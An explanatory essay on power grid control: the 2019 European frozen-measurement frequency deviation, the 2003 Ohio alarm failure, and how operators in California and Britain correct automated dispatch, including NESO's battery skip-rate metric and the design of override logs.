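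Amprion and Swissgrid, its counterpart for the south, then compared all the countries' control errors. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) explains how these errors can be checked. One country's export is another's import, so actual net exports add up to zero across the whole grid, and so do scheduled ones. That leaves only the frequency terms, so the control errors must add up to the combined K times the frequency deviation. With frequency 30 millihertz low, the total should have been about −800 megawatts, but the reported errors for north and south added up to a positive number. The two centres correctly concluded that at least one operator's controller had false inputs, but they could not tell from the total which one. At 15:46 Swissgrid emailed every grid operator on the continent, asking them to check their systems.

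At 17:00 Amprion telephoned TenneT and asked it to check its controller. TenneT's main and backup readings for each line agreed, because equipment at the control centre had copied both from the same frozen value. TenneT's control error also looked normal, as expected from the arithmetic above.

At 23:00, two hours after the frequency dropped to 49.808 hertz, TenneT telephoned all its neighbours and compared the flow on every shared line. The figures matched again, but this time TenneT was reading from other meters, such as those at Simbach, which had worked throughout. At 17:00, the staff and the controller had both used the same false value. By 23:00, the staff had the true value but did not know that the controller did not have it. The call confirmed that TenneT's display was right but did not check the controller's inputs.

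TenneT settled that question the next morning by comparing the controller's inputs directly with the line flows calculated elsewhere in its own system. It began at 08:00, found the difference and corrected it at 09:37. TenneT's computers had held the correct figures throughout the fault, which lasted 44 hours and 12 minutes.

Some operators acted sensibly before anyone knew the cause. The Serbian control centre saw the low frequency on the evening of 10 January and kept running a 300-megawatt hydroelectric unit that it had planned to disconnect. Five large operators agreed overnight that each would add 200 megawatts if frequency dropped sharply again. They could do this because each can measure frequency without relying on anyone else's meters.

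### The dispute over the cause, and the remedies

Three of the five recommendations in the 2019 investigation dealt with the hourly dips. Eurelectric (2019), which represents the European electricity industry, objected at a meeting that July. It thought the frozen measurements were the actual cause and the hourly dips only made matters worse, and it asked what the plan was for frozen measurements. It also worried that the wrong remedy would put an extra burden on companies in the market.

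The figures partly support both sides. Frequency was 192 millihertz low at 21:02, with about 60 coming from the standing deviation caused by the frozen readings and about 130 from the hourly dip. Without the frozen readings, the deviation would still have been large but of a familiar kind, since a dip in February 2018 reached 168 millihertz with no such fault. Frequency would have stayed near 49.94 hertz without the hourly dip, and RTE's customers would have kept their power. The choice of a "main" cause matters mostly because it decides who has to pay, and Eurelectric's members had an interest in the answer. Eurelectric was right, though, that the frozen readings received less attention, with only one recommendation on detecting them.

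In 2021, ENTSO-E described a fuller set of measures to prevent, detect and resolve such errors. The most direct preventive measure is an alarm that sounds when a reading has not changed for a set time, such as one minute. A one-minute alarm would have sounded at about 13:26 on 9 January, before the error had grown large enough to matter. Main and backup readings must now come from different sources over different communication paths, so that comparing them can reveal an error.

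Some operators also compare each reading with the output of a state estimator, which is software that combines many measurements with a model of the network to find the set of flows that fits them best. TenneT's estimator was correct throughout, so this check would have found the fault within minutes. Another check adds up the flows on all the lines that meet at a substation. The total must be zero because a substation stores no energy, and a frozen reading soon makes the total wrong. Operators can also compare the reading with the value from the operational meter, but in January 2019 this check would have missed the fault because that value had passed through the same dead link.

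To detect errors that other checks miss, Amprion and Swissgrid now have an alarm that sounds when the grid's clock gains or loses more than six seconds in four hours, an average frequency deviation of about 21 millihertz. Each company calculates the gain or loss by a different method. Between the start of the fault and 10:00 the next morning, the clock's lag grew from 14 seconds to 43, an average of 5.6 seconds every four hours. That average is below the threshold, but the deviation started small and grew, so the new alarm would probably have sounded during the night, some hours before Amprion noticed the problem. It would still have shown only that there was a fault somewhere on the continent.

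To resolve a fault, the two centres first confirm by telephone that the deviation is real and work through a checklist. If they cannot find the source, they contact every control room, and each works through its own checklist. In 2019, nearly six hours passed between Amprion's discovery and the email to all operators.

Continental Europe has since met its overall frequency target, which allows the frequency to be more than 50 millihertz from normal for up to 15,000 minutes a year. The total for 2025 was 13,922 minutes, according to ENTSO-E's *ALFC Report 2025*. Hourly dips make up most of that time, so the figure is weak evidence on whether the measurement checks work.

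Smaller errors of this kind have occurred in the United States. In White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports*, a law firm's digest of minor violations, a Louisiana company reported in 2012 that its system contained the flows on two new border lines but left them out of the control error. Another utility had failed to flag to its operators that one of 15 inputs was bad, and fixed the setting within two hours of discovering the problem. The formula in NERC's *BAL-005-1* (2016) subtracts a term for meter error, but that helps only with an error someone has already found. The standard therefore also requires that operators see quality flags for missing or invalid data in the control error.

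### The silent alarms of August 2003

In Ohio, before the blackout of 14 August 2003, the measurements were mostly correct, but the software that should have drawn attention to them had stopped. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

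The trouble began at FirstEnergy, the utility that supplied Cleveland and Akron. Its control system sounded an alarm whenever a circuit breaker opened or a line exceeded its limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new events queued behind it until the queue overflowed. No further alarms sounded, and nothing on the consoles showed that they had stopped. The rest of the system kept collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring control rooms.

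Operators who know that their alarms are off can page through the displays and look for trouble themselves, which is slow but works. FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms were off, and they took the silence to mean that all was well.

The backup made things worse. When the main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a standby machine. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. Displays that normally refreshed in one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement. Both servers had automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main one by 15:08. Diagnostics showed every program running, but the alarm program was still stalled. The staff had not told the control room about the failures and did not ask the operators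 whether their alarms were back.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's area and its surroundings, should also have noticed. It normally ran a state estimator every five minutes and used the results to test whether the grid could survive the loss of another line or plant. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a poor solution because its model showed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator automatically to work on the problem. The analyst had a good solution by 13:00 and a successful test by 13:07, but went to lunch without turning the trigger back on.

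MISO discovered this at about 14:40. By then another line, in southern Ohio, had failed, and the model did not include that failure either. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer spent 20 minutes trying to reconcile the estimator's results with that report. A call to PJM confirmed that the line was out. The estimator produced a good solution at 15:41 and returned to full automatic operation at 16:04.

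Meanwhile, FirstEnergy had lost three of the large lines that fed Cleveland, each after it touched a tree. The first switched off at 15:05, while carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load. The second followed at 15:32 and the third at 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

### Phone calls that contradicted the screens

People outside the control room had been reporting trouble for more than an hour. At 14:32 American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called about a shared line that had opened and reclosed at 14:27. FirstEnergy had no indication of it. AEP called again at 15:19 to say that equipment at its end had confirmed the event, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there were no alarms and so no visible problem. From about 15:35 two power plants reported voltage spikes, another FirstEnergy control centre asked why its fault recorders had triggered,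 and MISO called about a possible overload. The operators began to suspect a problem, but they thought it was on someone else's system.

Each caller knew only part of what had happened, and some of the information was wrong. A tree-trimming crew saw a line short-circuit but named a different line, which the operators could see was still carrying power. The operators also worked in separate rooms and kept separate handwritten logs, so nobody connected the calls.

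Even so, a rough calculation shows how much such calls should raise an operator's doubts about the alarms. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the alarms are dead, and that one outside report in 20 is mistaken. A report of a failed line with no matching alarm must be mistaken if the alarms work, but every report will lack a matching alarm if they are dead. Each such call therefore multiplies the odds that the alarms are dead by 20. One call raises the chance from 1 per cent to 17 per cent, and a second, about a different event, raises it to 80 per cent. The calls to FirstEnergy were not fully independent, so the real figures would be lower. Still, the operators doubted the calls because no alarm had sounded, when by the second or third call they had good reason to doubt the alarms instead. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before, which made another failure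 plausible.

At 15:42 an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating, and a few minutes later the shift supervisor warned a manager that they appeared to be losing the system. The only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody did this, and it may already have been too late. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line overloaded and switched off, and the failure spread across the Northeast within minutes.

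### Checks that would have exposed these faults

Both companies had backups that were only copies. TenneT's second reading repeated the first, and FirstEnergy's standby server inherited the stalled program. The value of a second measurement depends on how often one cause spoils both. If each reading is wrong with probability p, and a share s of those errors comes from a shared cause, then:

Chance that both are wrong ≈ s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

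If p is 1 in 1,000 and the errors have no shared causes, both readings are wrong one time in a million. If a tenth of the errors have a shared cause, that rises to about one time in 10,000. At TenneT both readings came from one meter over one link, so the backup offered no protection when that link failed. An independent reading would have exposed the fault by the 17:00 check if someone had compared it with the value the controller was using. In Ohio, AEP's equipment at the far end of the shared line provided such an independent reading. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked AEP's report against the breaker positions that their own system was still collecting.

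An age stamp shows when a value last arrived. At 17:00 on 10 January, a stamp on TenneT's controller would have shown that the readings were more than 27 hours old. This works only if meters report at regular intervals even when nothing has changed, because otherwise an old reading may still be correct. The stamp must also record when the meter sent the value, not when the screen displayed it, or a frozen reading would look new each time the screen refreshed, every few seconds.

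At MISO, a timestamp on the estimator's results would have shown at 14:00 that the program, which was meant to run every five minutes, had produced nothing for about an hour. At FirstEnergy, the time of the last alarm would have been a useful hint that the alarm system had stopped working, since voltages were low that afternoon and a neighbouring utility was reporting a fault. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists data that has not updated within a set period as one of the quality problems that a control room's criteria may cover.

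An alarm system that reported its own failure would have helped FirstEnergy most. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that notifies the operators on shift when the alarm processor fails. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of reliability coordinators, the role MISO held in 2003. The federal regulator approved the first version of that standard in September 2016, 13 years after the blackout. A common design uses a "heartbeat", a signal that the alarm processor sends at short intervals, and a second program that sounds a warning if the signal stops. Under NERC's guidance, a stall of the alarm processor must not also stop the monitor.

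FirstEnergy's diagnostics checked whether the alarm program was running, and it was. A safer test sends a dummy event through the whole chain every minute or so and confirms that it appears on the operator's console. Failure notices also have to reach the operators. FirstEnergy's servers promptly sent notices of their own failures, but only to the computer staff. A notice to the operators soon after 14:14 would have given them about 50 minutes to start checking the displays by hand before the first of the three lines failed.

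Such monitors can also produce false alarms. A line that is out for repair correctly reads zero for days, so an alarm for unchanged values would sound until someone silenced it. If nobody turns the alarm back on when the line returns to service, the line's readings can freeze unnoticed.

MISO's analyst made the same kind of omission, and a reminder could have prevented it. The software could require anyone who turns off a trigger, silences an alarm or types in a value by hand to enter an expected end time. At that time, it would show the shift operator a prompt to restore the normal setting. It shouldn't restore the setting automatically, because the repair may still be under way. NERC's guidance counts a manually entered value as a possible quality problem, and some European operators check once a day which readings someone has deactivated, but a daily check would have come far too late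 at MISO.

A reminder at 13:15 to turn the trigger back on might have changed what happened that afternoon. The estimator would have run and failed within about five minutes of the line loss at 14:02, but with the trigger off it did not run until 14:40. MISO then needed an hour to reach a good solution. If that hour had started at 14:07, it would have ended just after FirstEnergy lost its first large line and 24 minutes before it lost the second. MISO could then have warned FirstEnergy that its grid could no longer safely lose another line, although the warning would have been one more phone call with no alarm to support it.

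## Correcting automated dispatch in normal operation

Frozen readings and silent alarms are rare, but operators correct dispatch every day, even when the software has accurate data about the grid. California's operators routinely add megawatts to the demand forecast. British engineers often skip a cheaper unit and pay for a more expensive one. Operators may make these corrections because they distrust the software, because the software is poor, or because the grid has limits that the software does not account for. Both control rooms publish enough detail to partly distinguish these causes.

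### Adding megawatts to California's forecast

California's software plans each part of the evening several times. A run about an hour ahead fixes exchanges with neighbouring grids, a run every 15 minutes can turn on fast-starting plants, and a run every five minutes sends the final instructions. Operators can make a different load adjustment in each run.

The largest adjustments come around sunset, when solar output disappears while demand is still high. California ISO's market monitor found that between 6 and 7 pm in 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 megawatts in the hour-ahead and 15-minute runs, but only about 430 in the five-minute run. The evening average for the two earlier runs was down from about 1,800 megawatts in 2023 and 2024, while the five-minute average changed little. Morning adjustments grew, with the highest hourly average in the two earlier runs rising from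 about 70 megawatts in 2024 to 770 in 2025.

The monitor explains that operators want to make up for plants that produce less than instructed and to have spare capacity that can raise its output quickly. The second reason seems to matter more in the evening. If plants regularly fell 1,400 megawatts short, they would still be short five minutes before delivery, yet by then operators have withdrawn about 70 per cent of the addition. Forecast errors shrink as delivery approaches, but ordinary errors go in both directions and would mostly cancel out over a year. Most of the 970 megawatts that operators withdraw therefore appears to be a precaution.

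The software buys some flexible capacity itself as insurance, but the amount it buys in the 15-minute run covers only that run and the three five-minute runs within it. An operator at five o'clock may be worried about conditions at eight. California ISO's market monitor recommends adding a product that would secure flexible capacity several hours ahead. Until the software has one, operators can get a similar result by entering a demand forecast higher than the demand they expect.

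Some of the largest adjustments were responses to unusual days. Additions of 2,500 megawatts or more in the middle of the day occurred mainly on 14 and 15 March 2025, when solar output was unusually low and plants were deviating from their instructions. Most of the extreme evening values came during a record heat wave in late May. Unusual days do not explain California's everyday average, however. Most operators of the many neighbouring grids in its real-time market, unlike California's, adjust more in the five-minute run than in the 15-minute run. California's larger solar fleet may account for part of the difference. The monitor traces the large morning and evening additions to 2017.

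When operators add more demand to one market run than to the next, they shift the two prices by different amounts. Suppose each extra 1,000 megawatts of demand raises the price by $5 per megawatt-hour. Adding 1,400 megawatts raises the 15-minute price by $7, and adding 430 raises the five-minute price by $2.15. The same electricity costs $4.85 more per megawatt-hour in the earlier market, even though the grid has not changed. The gap can widen further because the imports and plants that the earlier runs brought in are still there five minutes before delivery, and the extra supply lowers the later price.

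During peak hours in 2025, 15-minute prices were only slightly above five-minute prices, and the monitor attributes the difference to load adjustment. Even a small difference affects a lot of money, because every seller in the 15-minute market receives the higher price, not just the plants the operator wanted in reserve.

### Extra capacity the day before

Operators also add to the forecast a day ahead. After the day-ahead market closes, the software runs again, compares the power plants it has scheduled with the demand the ISO expects, and reserves more capacity if they fall short. Operators can raise the target to allow for errors in the forecasts of demand, wind and solar. They added an average of 370 megawatts per hour in 2025, 43 per cent less than the 656 megawatts in 2024. They added the most in the summer and nothing late at night.

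A formula gives a suggested amount to add, and operators choose how cautious it should be. At the 97.5th percentile, the addition should cover all but the worst 2.5 per cent of errors. Daily data on the setting was not available, so the monitor estimated its use in 2025 from the size of the additions. It estimated that operators chose the 97.5th percentile on 4 per cent of days, the 75th on 11 per cent and the 50th on 33 per cent, and added nothing on the other 52 per cent.

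The names of the settings are also misleading. An addition at the 50th percentile should cover half of the errors, but in 2025 it covered about 80 per cent, because the formula predicts the largest error in each hour and most quarter-hours have smaller ones. The monitor estimates that this makes the 50th-percentile setting about 850 megawatts higher than it needs to be. This lowest setting was therefore fairly cautious, even if an operator who chose it thought it was a gamble. The formula for the 97.5th-percentile setting uses 180 past observations for each hour, so only four or five fall in the most extreme 2.5 per cent, which is too few to show a pattern.

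The run reserved 47 per cent less capacity in 2024 than in 2023, which the monitor attributes to new rules for setting the operators' additions. Reserved capacity rose by 15 per cent in 2025, to 440 megawatts, even though operators were adding less. The main cause was that traders without power plants sold more power in the day-ahead market, and the software automatically replaces those sales with real capacity.

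In May 2026 California opened its day-ahead market to neighbouring grids and introduced a reserve product that replaced the operators' manual additions and was meant to cover the same errors. Its target was initially the 90th percentile, and the ISO was to consider raising it to the 97.5th for every hour of every day. The monitor argued that this would probably be much too high, because operators had chosen that level on only 4 per cent of days.

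### Direct orders and blocked instructions

Exceptional dispatches, which are orders to particular plants, involve far less energy than load adjustments. In 2025 they supplied 0.41 per cent of California's demand, up from 0.34 per cent in 2024. Plants that operators had ordered to start or stay on at minimum output, largely to support voltage, produced 59 per cent of this energy. Another 28 per cent was energy that the market would probably have bought anyway, because the plants had bid below the market price.

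Only the remaining 13 per cent, or about 0.05 per cent of demand, was energy that the software would not have dispatched because of its price. The main reason operators logged for ordering it was to test new plants, which had not yet begun to submit bids. Very little of this looks like distrust of the software. The orders added $8.4 million to costs in 2025, about 0.1 per cent of the $8.46 billion California spent on wholesale electricity.

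Operators log a reason for every exceptional dispatch. According to CAISO's monthly *Section 10 Market Manual Adjustment*, planned transmission outages accounted for 68.5 per cent of the volume in January 2026, unit testing for 15.9 per cent and voltage support for 8.7 per cent. An outside reviewer can check reasons like these because planned outages have their own records and new plants have test schedules.

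The reason the operator logs also affects what a plant earns. A plant that knows the operator has no alternative could demand a very high price, so the ISO limits the price when the operator gives certain reasons, such as a local transmission problem with too few competing plants. A wrong log entry can therefore cost customers money, so others have a motive to check it.

When operators block an instruction to start or stop a plant, it is usually a shutdown (63 per cent of blocks in 2025 and 76 per cent in 2024). The monitor lists bad measurements, faults in the information systems and gaps in the software's model among the causes. For example, the software has trouble dispatching pumped storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill, because it does not represent all their operating characteristics. Operators are probably also being cautious, since leaving a plant on for an extra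 hour wastes some fuel, but a plant that stops may not be able to restart before the evening peak.

A block can have unintended consequences. Some large plants must stay off for several hours once they stop. If the gap between two scheduled runs is exactly that long and the dispatcher delays the shutdown to think about it, the plant no longer has time to stop and restart, so it must run through the whole gap. CAISO's *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026), a public meeting held that January, described a planned remedy. The software would make the shutdown binding and show the dispatcher a code explaining why. A dispatcher who still wanted the plant on would have to issue an exceptional dispatch, which is a deliberate order with a logged reason.

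Operators can also reject an entire five-minute solution, along with its prices. They have done so since 2011, when ISO staff and market participants were concerned that prices known to be wrong were still being published. The number of rejected intervals rose by about a third in 2025. The software can also automatically block a solution when the result crosses a set threshold, for instance if demand appears to halve within one interval.

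### A winter with almost no load adjustment

In late December 2025 CAISO began a pilot programme to address the root causes of load adjustment in its real-time runs. The April session of its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2026) reported that adjustments in the hour-ahead run averaged 50 megawatts in peak hours in January and February 2026, down from 1,400 in the same months of 2025. Operators used them 1.3 per cent of the time in January and 0.5 per cent in February. The exchanges with neighbouring grids planned in the 15-minute run also came closer to those in the five-minute run.

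Operators under such a programme might get the same insurance in another way, but there is no sign of this in the total volume of exceptional dispatch. It was 156,988 megawatt-hours in December and 156,062 in January, and most of January's orders were for transmission outages. Day-ahead additions were also minimal from October to January.

The pilot is good evidence that California did not need most of its winter adjustments, since they fell by 96 per cent and the ISO described the season as relatively quiet despite a winter storm in January. It is much weaker evidence about summer, when evening demand is higher. Operators also had more capacity available at short notice than in the previous winter, so they had less need for precautionary adjustments. Because the reduction came from a programme, it does not show whether operators had come to trust the forecast or were following a new policy.

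A smaller change left less doubt about the cause. Occasionally the data for one plant contained limits that no solution could satisfy, so the whole market run failed and staff removed the plant from the market by hand. The ISO fixed this defect on 13 November 2025, and staff no longer have to work around it. The software now relaxes the impossible limit by just enough to find a solution. By January this had prevented six failures of the five-minute run.

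### Why British engineers passed over small batteries

In Britain, engineers have traditionally chosen the units themselves and sent each one an instruction. This favours large power stations. If an engineer needs 300 megawatts, one gas plant may supply it all, whereas 50-megawatt batteries would need six instructions. At 30 seconds each, those would take three minutes, and the need might have changed by then. A busy engineer could reasonably choose the gas plant even if the batteries were cheaper.

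NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), a January meeting with the industry, still listed this explanation among those NESO had yet to test. There is some support for it in what happened after December 2023, when the Open Balancing Platform began to let engineers instruct batteries and other small units in bulk. NESO found that the number of instructions to batteries rose by 1,347 per cent between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2025, and the energy involved by 425 per cent.

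Batteries received 14.5 times as many instructions for 5.25 times as much energy, so the average instruction shrank by almost two-thirds. This would be expected if the effort of sending an instruction had discouraged engineers from using small amounts. But the number of batteries was also growing, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the platform. For small units other than batteries, the energy rose by only 31 per cent.

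NESO took more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of about one every 13 seconds, according to *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* by its director of system operations, Dyke. Individual instructions had become impractical at that volume. With bulk dispatch, the engineer decides roughly how much energy the batteries should provide, and the software decides which of them provide it. The engineer's role is then much like that of a PJM dispatcher who judges whether a whole solution is reasonable.

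### How NESO calculates the skip rate

For each five-minute period, NESO adds up the energy that the control room bought for balancing, treating increases and decreases in output separately. It then ranks every available unit by price and finds the cheapest set that could have supplied the same amount. Any energy in that set that the control room did not use counts as skipped:

Skip rate = skipped energy ÷ energy bought

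Suppose the control room needs 100 megawatts more for five minutes. Battery A offers 40 megawatts at £70 per megawatt-hour, battery B offers 30 at £75, battery C offers 30 at £80, and a gas plant offers up to 100 at £90. The engineers have divided the units into a battery zone and a gas zone, and have decided to take 40 megawatts from the batteries and 60 from gas. They choose the cheapest unit in each zone, so they use battery A and the gas plant.

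The three batteries together would have been cheaper. Batteries B and C count as skipped, so the skip rate is 60 ÷ 100, or 60 per cent. The extra cost for the five minutes is:

(60 × £90 − 30 × £75 − 30 × £80) ÷ 12 = £62.50

The skips in this example resulted from how the engineers had split the need between the two zones. Nobody overruled any software or was biased against batteries.

The rate also depends on which units count as available. If battery C is being held to respond to changes in frequency, the newest version of the method excludes it. The cheapest set is then battery A, battery B and 30 megawatts of gas. Only battery B counts as skipped, so the rate falls to 30 per cent and the extra cost to £37.50.

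A skip can also save money. Suppose battery B has only 2.5 megawatt-hours left, enough for these five minutes, and could instead replace a plant charging £150 per megawatt-hour at the evening peak. Using the battery now would save customers £37.50, while waiting would save them £187.50, or £150 more. Waiting would still count as a skip, because the method assesses each five-minute period separately.

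NESO applies its exclusions in stages. It removes wind farms that cannot raise their output, units behind congested lines, actions taken to solve network problems, and units that need more than half an hour's notice. Before any exclusions, skipped energy was 64 per cent of the energy bought in the volumes that NESO presented in January 2026. The figure was 40 per cent after these exclusions, and 37 per cent after a further stage removed units that provide mandatory frequency response. A skip rate therefore means little unless the stage is given.

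### How far the rate has fallen, and what skips cost

The average skip rate for batteries fell from 49 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 38 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform*. The rate for pumped storage fell from 59 to 49 per cent. *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, a presentation by NESO staff (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026), gives monthly rates for all technologies together of 38 to 43 per cent from January to May 2025 and 29 to 31 per cent in the same months of 2026.

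These figures cannot establish how the launch of bulk dispatch affected the skip rate, because NESO did not store all the data needed for the calculation until mid-December 2024, a year after the launch, and earlier estimates used other methods. Later comparisons will also be difficult. On 25 June 2026 NESO began to use new data on how much energy each battery can deliver, and it planned to exclude units that hold certain reserve contracts. Excluding those units will lower the rate even if engineers make the same choices.

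NESO attributes the fall to better tools, including one that shows engineers the skip rate in near-real time and which units to instruct next to keep it low. It also assigned an engineer to battery dispatch around the clock. Most of the improvement for batteries seems to have come during 2025, since Kirk Wilson and colleagues found that the battery skip rate stayed roughly constant in the first months of 2026.

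Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion. Between June and August 2026, batteries offered more than twice as much energy as in the previous summer, but NESO took almost exactly the same amount, so the share it accepted roughly halved. This does not contradict the official series, which covers earlier months and counts only offers in the cheapest set. Many of the extra offers may have been too expensive to qualify. Still, the finding shows why an owner could see little benefit from a lower skip rate.

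NESO estimated that skips cost about £2.9 million a month in 2025, or 3.5 per cent of its spending on balancing energy in its main market. It compared the cost of the actions it took in each period with the cost of the cheapest set of actions. It considers the figure very likely an overestimate, because the comparison uses hindsight and lets a battery supply energy in one period without having any less for the next. The estimate fell by about 10 per cent when NESO assumed a limit of two full cycles a day for each battery, and by about 25 per cent with a limit of one.

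A skip rate of zero would not be a sensible goal. NESO provisionally estimates that a rate of at least 21 per cent is unavoidable under the current method, and in January it proposed a target of about 30 per cent. It acknowledged that a lower skip rate does not guarantee a lower cost. In the example above, an engineer who watches the rate on a screen could improve it by using battery B at once, but customers would be £150 worse off.

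### The search for causes

In April 2026 NESO completed a statistical study of why skips occur. *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports on 25 hypotheses from staff workshops and a first look at the data. The analysts used more than 25 datasets and more than 70 variables, or over 420 counting the same variables at different time delays. They looked for correlations, tested whether changes in one variable came before changes in the skip rate, and compared more than 8,000 combinations of causal models.

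The analysts rated each effect as weak, moderate or strong. A strong effect changes the skip rate by more than 2 per cent, accounts for more than 5 per cent of the skipped or out-of-order energy, or has a correlation above 0.7. The corresponding limits for a weak effect are 0.5 per cent, 1 per cent and 0.3. Where the measures disagreed, the analysts used their judgement.

Dispatch zones contribute strongly to skips, where engineers use a more expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one in another sits idle. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* explains that engineers group units by area and type, such as north, south, wind, battery and pumped storage, to manage their workload and suit the existing dispatch algorithm. Each unit belongs to one zone, and the zones don't match the congested parts of the network. NESO expects this to improve as it upgrades its systems.

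Reserve services also had a strong effect on the skip rate. NESO pays some units to stay ready for sudden shortages, and using their energy for ordinary balancing would make it unavailable when a shortage came. The same is true of mandatory frequency response, whose effect NESO also rated as strong. In both cases, the skip rate included energy already committed to another job.

The software also caused some skips. NESO rated both the dispatch advice from its older system and the Open Balancing Platform as moderate causes. The platform looks for the lowest total cost over a period longer than five minutes. An engineer who followed either tool exactly could still produce skips. Failed communication links to the units, errors in wind forecasts and the practice of holding some units back before the evening peak also had moderate effects.

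The decisions of individual engineers had only a weak effect. In an anonymised comparison, an engineer's total experience was weakly related to skips, and the relationship was moderate for people with fewer shifts in the data. NESO says both results have "clear limitations". Someone with few shifts may be new or may be an experienced manager covering for a colleague, and an average over few shifts is unreliable.

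The study gives some reason to doubt that a few stubborn individuals cause the skips, but it does not rule out the control room as a whole as a cause. A comparison between engineers can only detect what they do differently. If every engineer avoided batteries on windy evenings, the habit could cause thousands of skips and the comparison would not detect it. NESO itself classifies the split between zones as operational discretion, and the split is the strongest effect in that category.

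The conclusions are also less firm than the ratings suggest. NESO describes the relationships as often non-linear, intermittent or contradictory, and its attempt to model many causes together was inconclusive. Between January and April, the rating for actions to create reserve fell from moderate to weak, because the early correlation was probably spurious, and the rating for the replacement of wind energy rose from weak to moderate. Even if none of the 420 variables had any real effect, about 21 would pass a test at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. NESO's use of several methods reduces the risk of such false positives but does not remove it.

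### The battery owners' complaint

In 2024, leading battery developers claimed in an open letter that NESO was ignoring their batteries in favour of more expensive gas plants. NESO's response that autumn included an updated dispatch algorithm, more resources in the control room and a published definition of the skip rate, according to Current±'s *NESO publishes plan to improve battery skip rates*.

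The later figures support much of the complaint. In early 2025, engineers passed over cheaper batteries in nearly half of the cases that the method counts, and NESO accepted that skip rates were too high. The rate then fell by 11 percentage points within a year, although the grid had become no simpler, so much of the skipping must have been avoidable. The suggestion that engineers preferred gas is less convincing, because they often pass over gas as well. Large gas plants and batteries together make up most of the skipped energy.

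Battery owners have a strong case against engineers holding batteries back in case they need them later. At the January forum, one participant argued that NESO already buys reserve services to guarantee capacity, and should buy more if it needs more. An owner whose battery is held back informally is not paid for the wait, as they would be under a reserve contract, and may not know why the battery was not used. NESO replied that its method still counts these cases as skips.

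NESO's *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (2026) records that many in the industry would like batteries to have the same skip rate as fossil fuel plants. Equal rates would be easy to check but might not be the right goal. A gas plant that runs now can usually run again in an hour, but a battery may be empty by then, so an engineer has good reason to save the battery more often.

The control room's best argument for correcting automated dispatch involves storage behind a congested line. Suppose a full battery in Scotland is due to export 50 megawatt-hours while the lines to England are full. Its operator asks £20 per megawatt-hour to keep it off, and the operator of a wind farm next to it asks £30. NESO accepts the cheaper offer and pays £1,000. But the battery is still full, so its operator sells the same energy again for the next hour, and NESO has to pay again. If the congestion lasts four hours,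 NESO pays £4,000. If an engineer had paid the wind farm £1,500 in the first hour instead, the battery would have emptied and stopped adding to the congestion.

Kirk Wilson and colleagues estimate that this pattern cost between £58.2 million and £97.9 million in 2025. Even the lower figure is well above the roughly £35 million that a year of ordinary skips cost. They call the owners' behaviour rational and blame the incentives. Engineers sometimes skip such batteries deliberately, but not consistently, so owners cannot predict whether theirs will be skipped. On 29 October 2026 NESO opened a consultation on its shortlisted options. In the summer, the leading option was a rule that engineers should turn down generators before storage.

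Storage owners dispute the remedy. According to Modo Energy's *Constraints retrading* (2026), pumped hydro accounts for 78 per cent of the behaviour NESO is targeting and batteries for the rest, and the rule would stop storage from using the balancing market to charge from surplus wind. Regen's *ESN response to NESO feedback request on repetitive retrading options* (2026) reports a warning from storage owners that a series of separate reforms could discourage investment. A published rule would at least be open to challenge. NESO also considered adding the expected cost of repeated trades to the prices engineers see, which would address the problem more directly, but found that current technology could not predict the market's behaviour in real time.

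### What an override log has to record

Neither control room's records fully explain its operators' choices. California records a reason for each exceptional dispatch, but its monitor had to guess which level of caution operators chose a day ahead. NESO can list every skip since December 2024, but it needed a large statistical study to work out why they happened, and many of the reasons are still uncertain. It now plans to log key decisions and the reasons for them.

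A useful log stores the software's proposal before the operator changes it. Otherwise, a British skip that came from following the dispatch advice looks the same as one that came from rejecting it. The log should also include the prices, forecasts, limits and measurements the operator could see at the time, since later corrections can make a sensible decision look foolish. It should record the operator's action, including its size and when the operator expects to end it.

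The operator then adds a reason from a short list and, where possible, a reference others can check, such as an outage number, a voltage study or a reserve contract. If the correction is a precaution, the entry should name the risk and the time, as in "Solar may fall 1,000 megawatts short between six and eight," rather than just "reliability." Someone can then test the claim the next day.

Finally, an analyst reruns the software without the override and adds the result. For a load adjustment of 1,400 megawatts, this would show whether the grid would have run short without the addition and what the addition cost. One evening proves little, because insurance is often worth having even when nothing goes wrong. Over a few hundred evenings, the reruns would show how often operators needed the extra capacity and how much of it. The three explanations should then leave different traces:

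| Explanation | What the log would probably show |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the software | Overrides differ between operators in the same conditions, cite no record that others can check, and rarely prove necessary in the reruns |
| A poor tool | Different operators make the same correction in the same conditions, and stop when the software improves |
| A real constraint | A separate record of the constraint existed before the override, and the rerun breaks that limit |

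California's excluded plants fit the second row well, and its orders for planned outages fit the third. The evening load adjustments are harder to classify. Operators as a group made them year after year, which suggests a gap in the software, but the near-total halt in early 2026 suggests that part of the practice was no longer needed. Distrust shared by all operators would also look like a poor tool in this table until someone ran the reruns. The log must also include the proposals that operators accepted, because over-reliance can't be measured without them.

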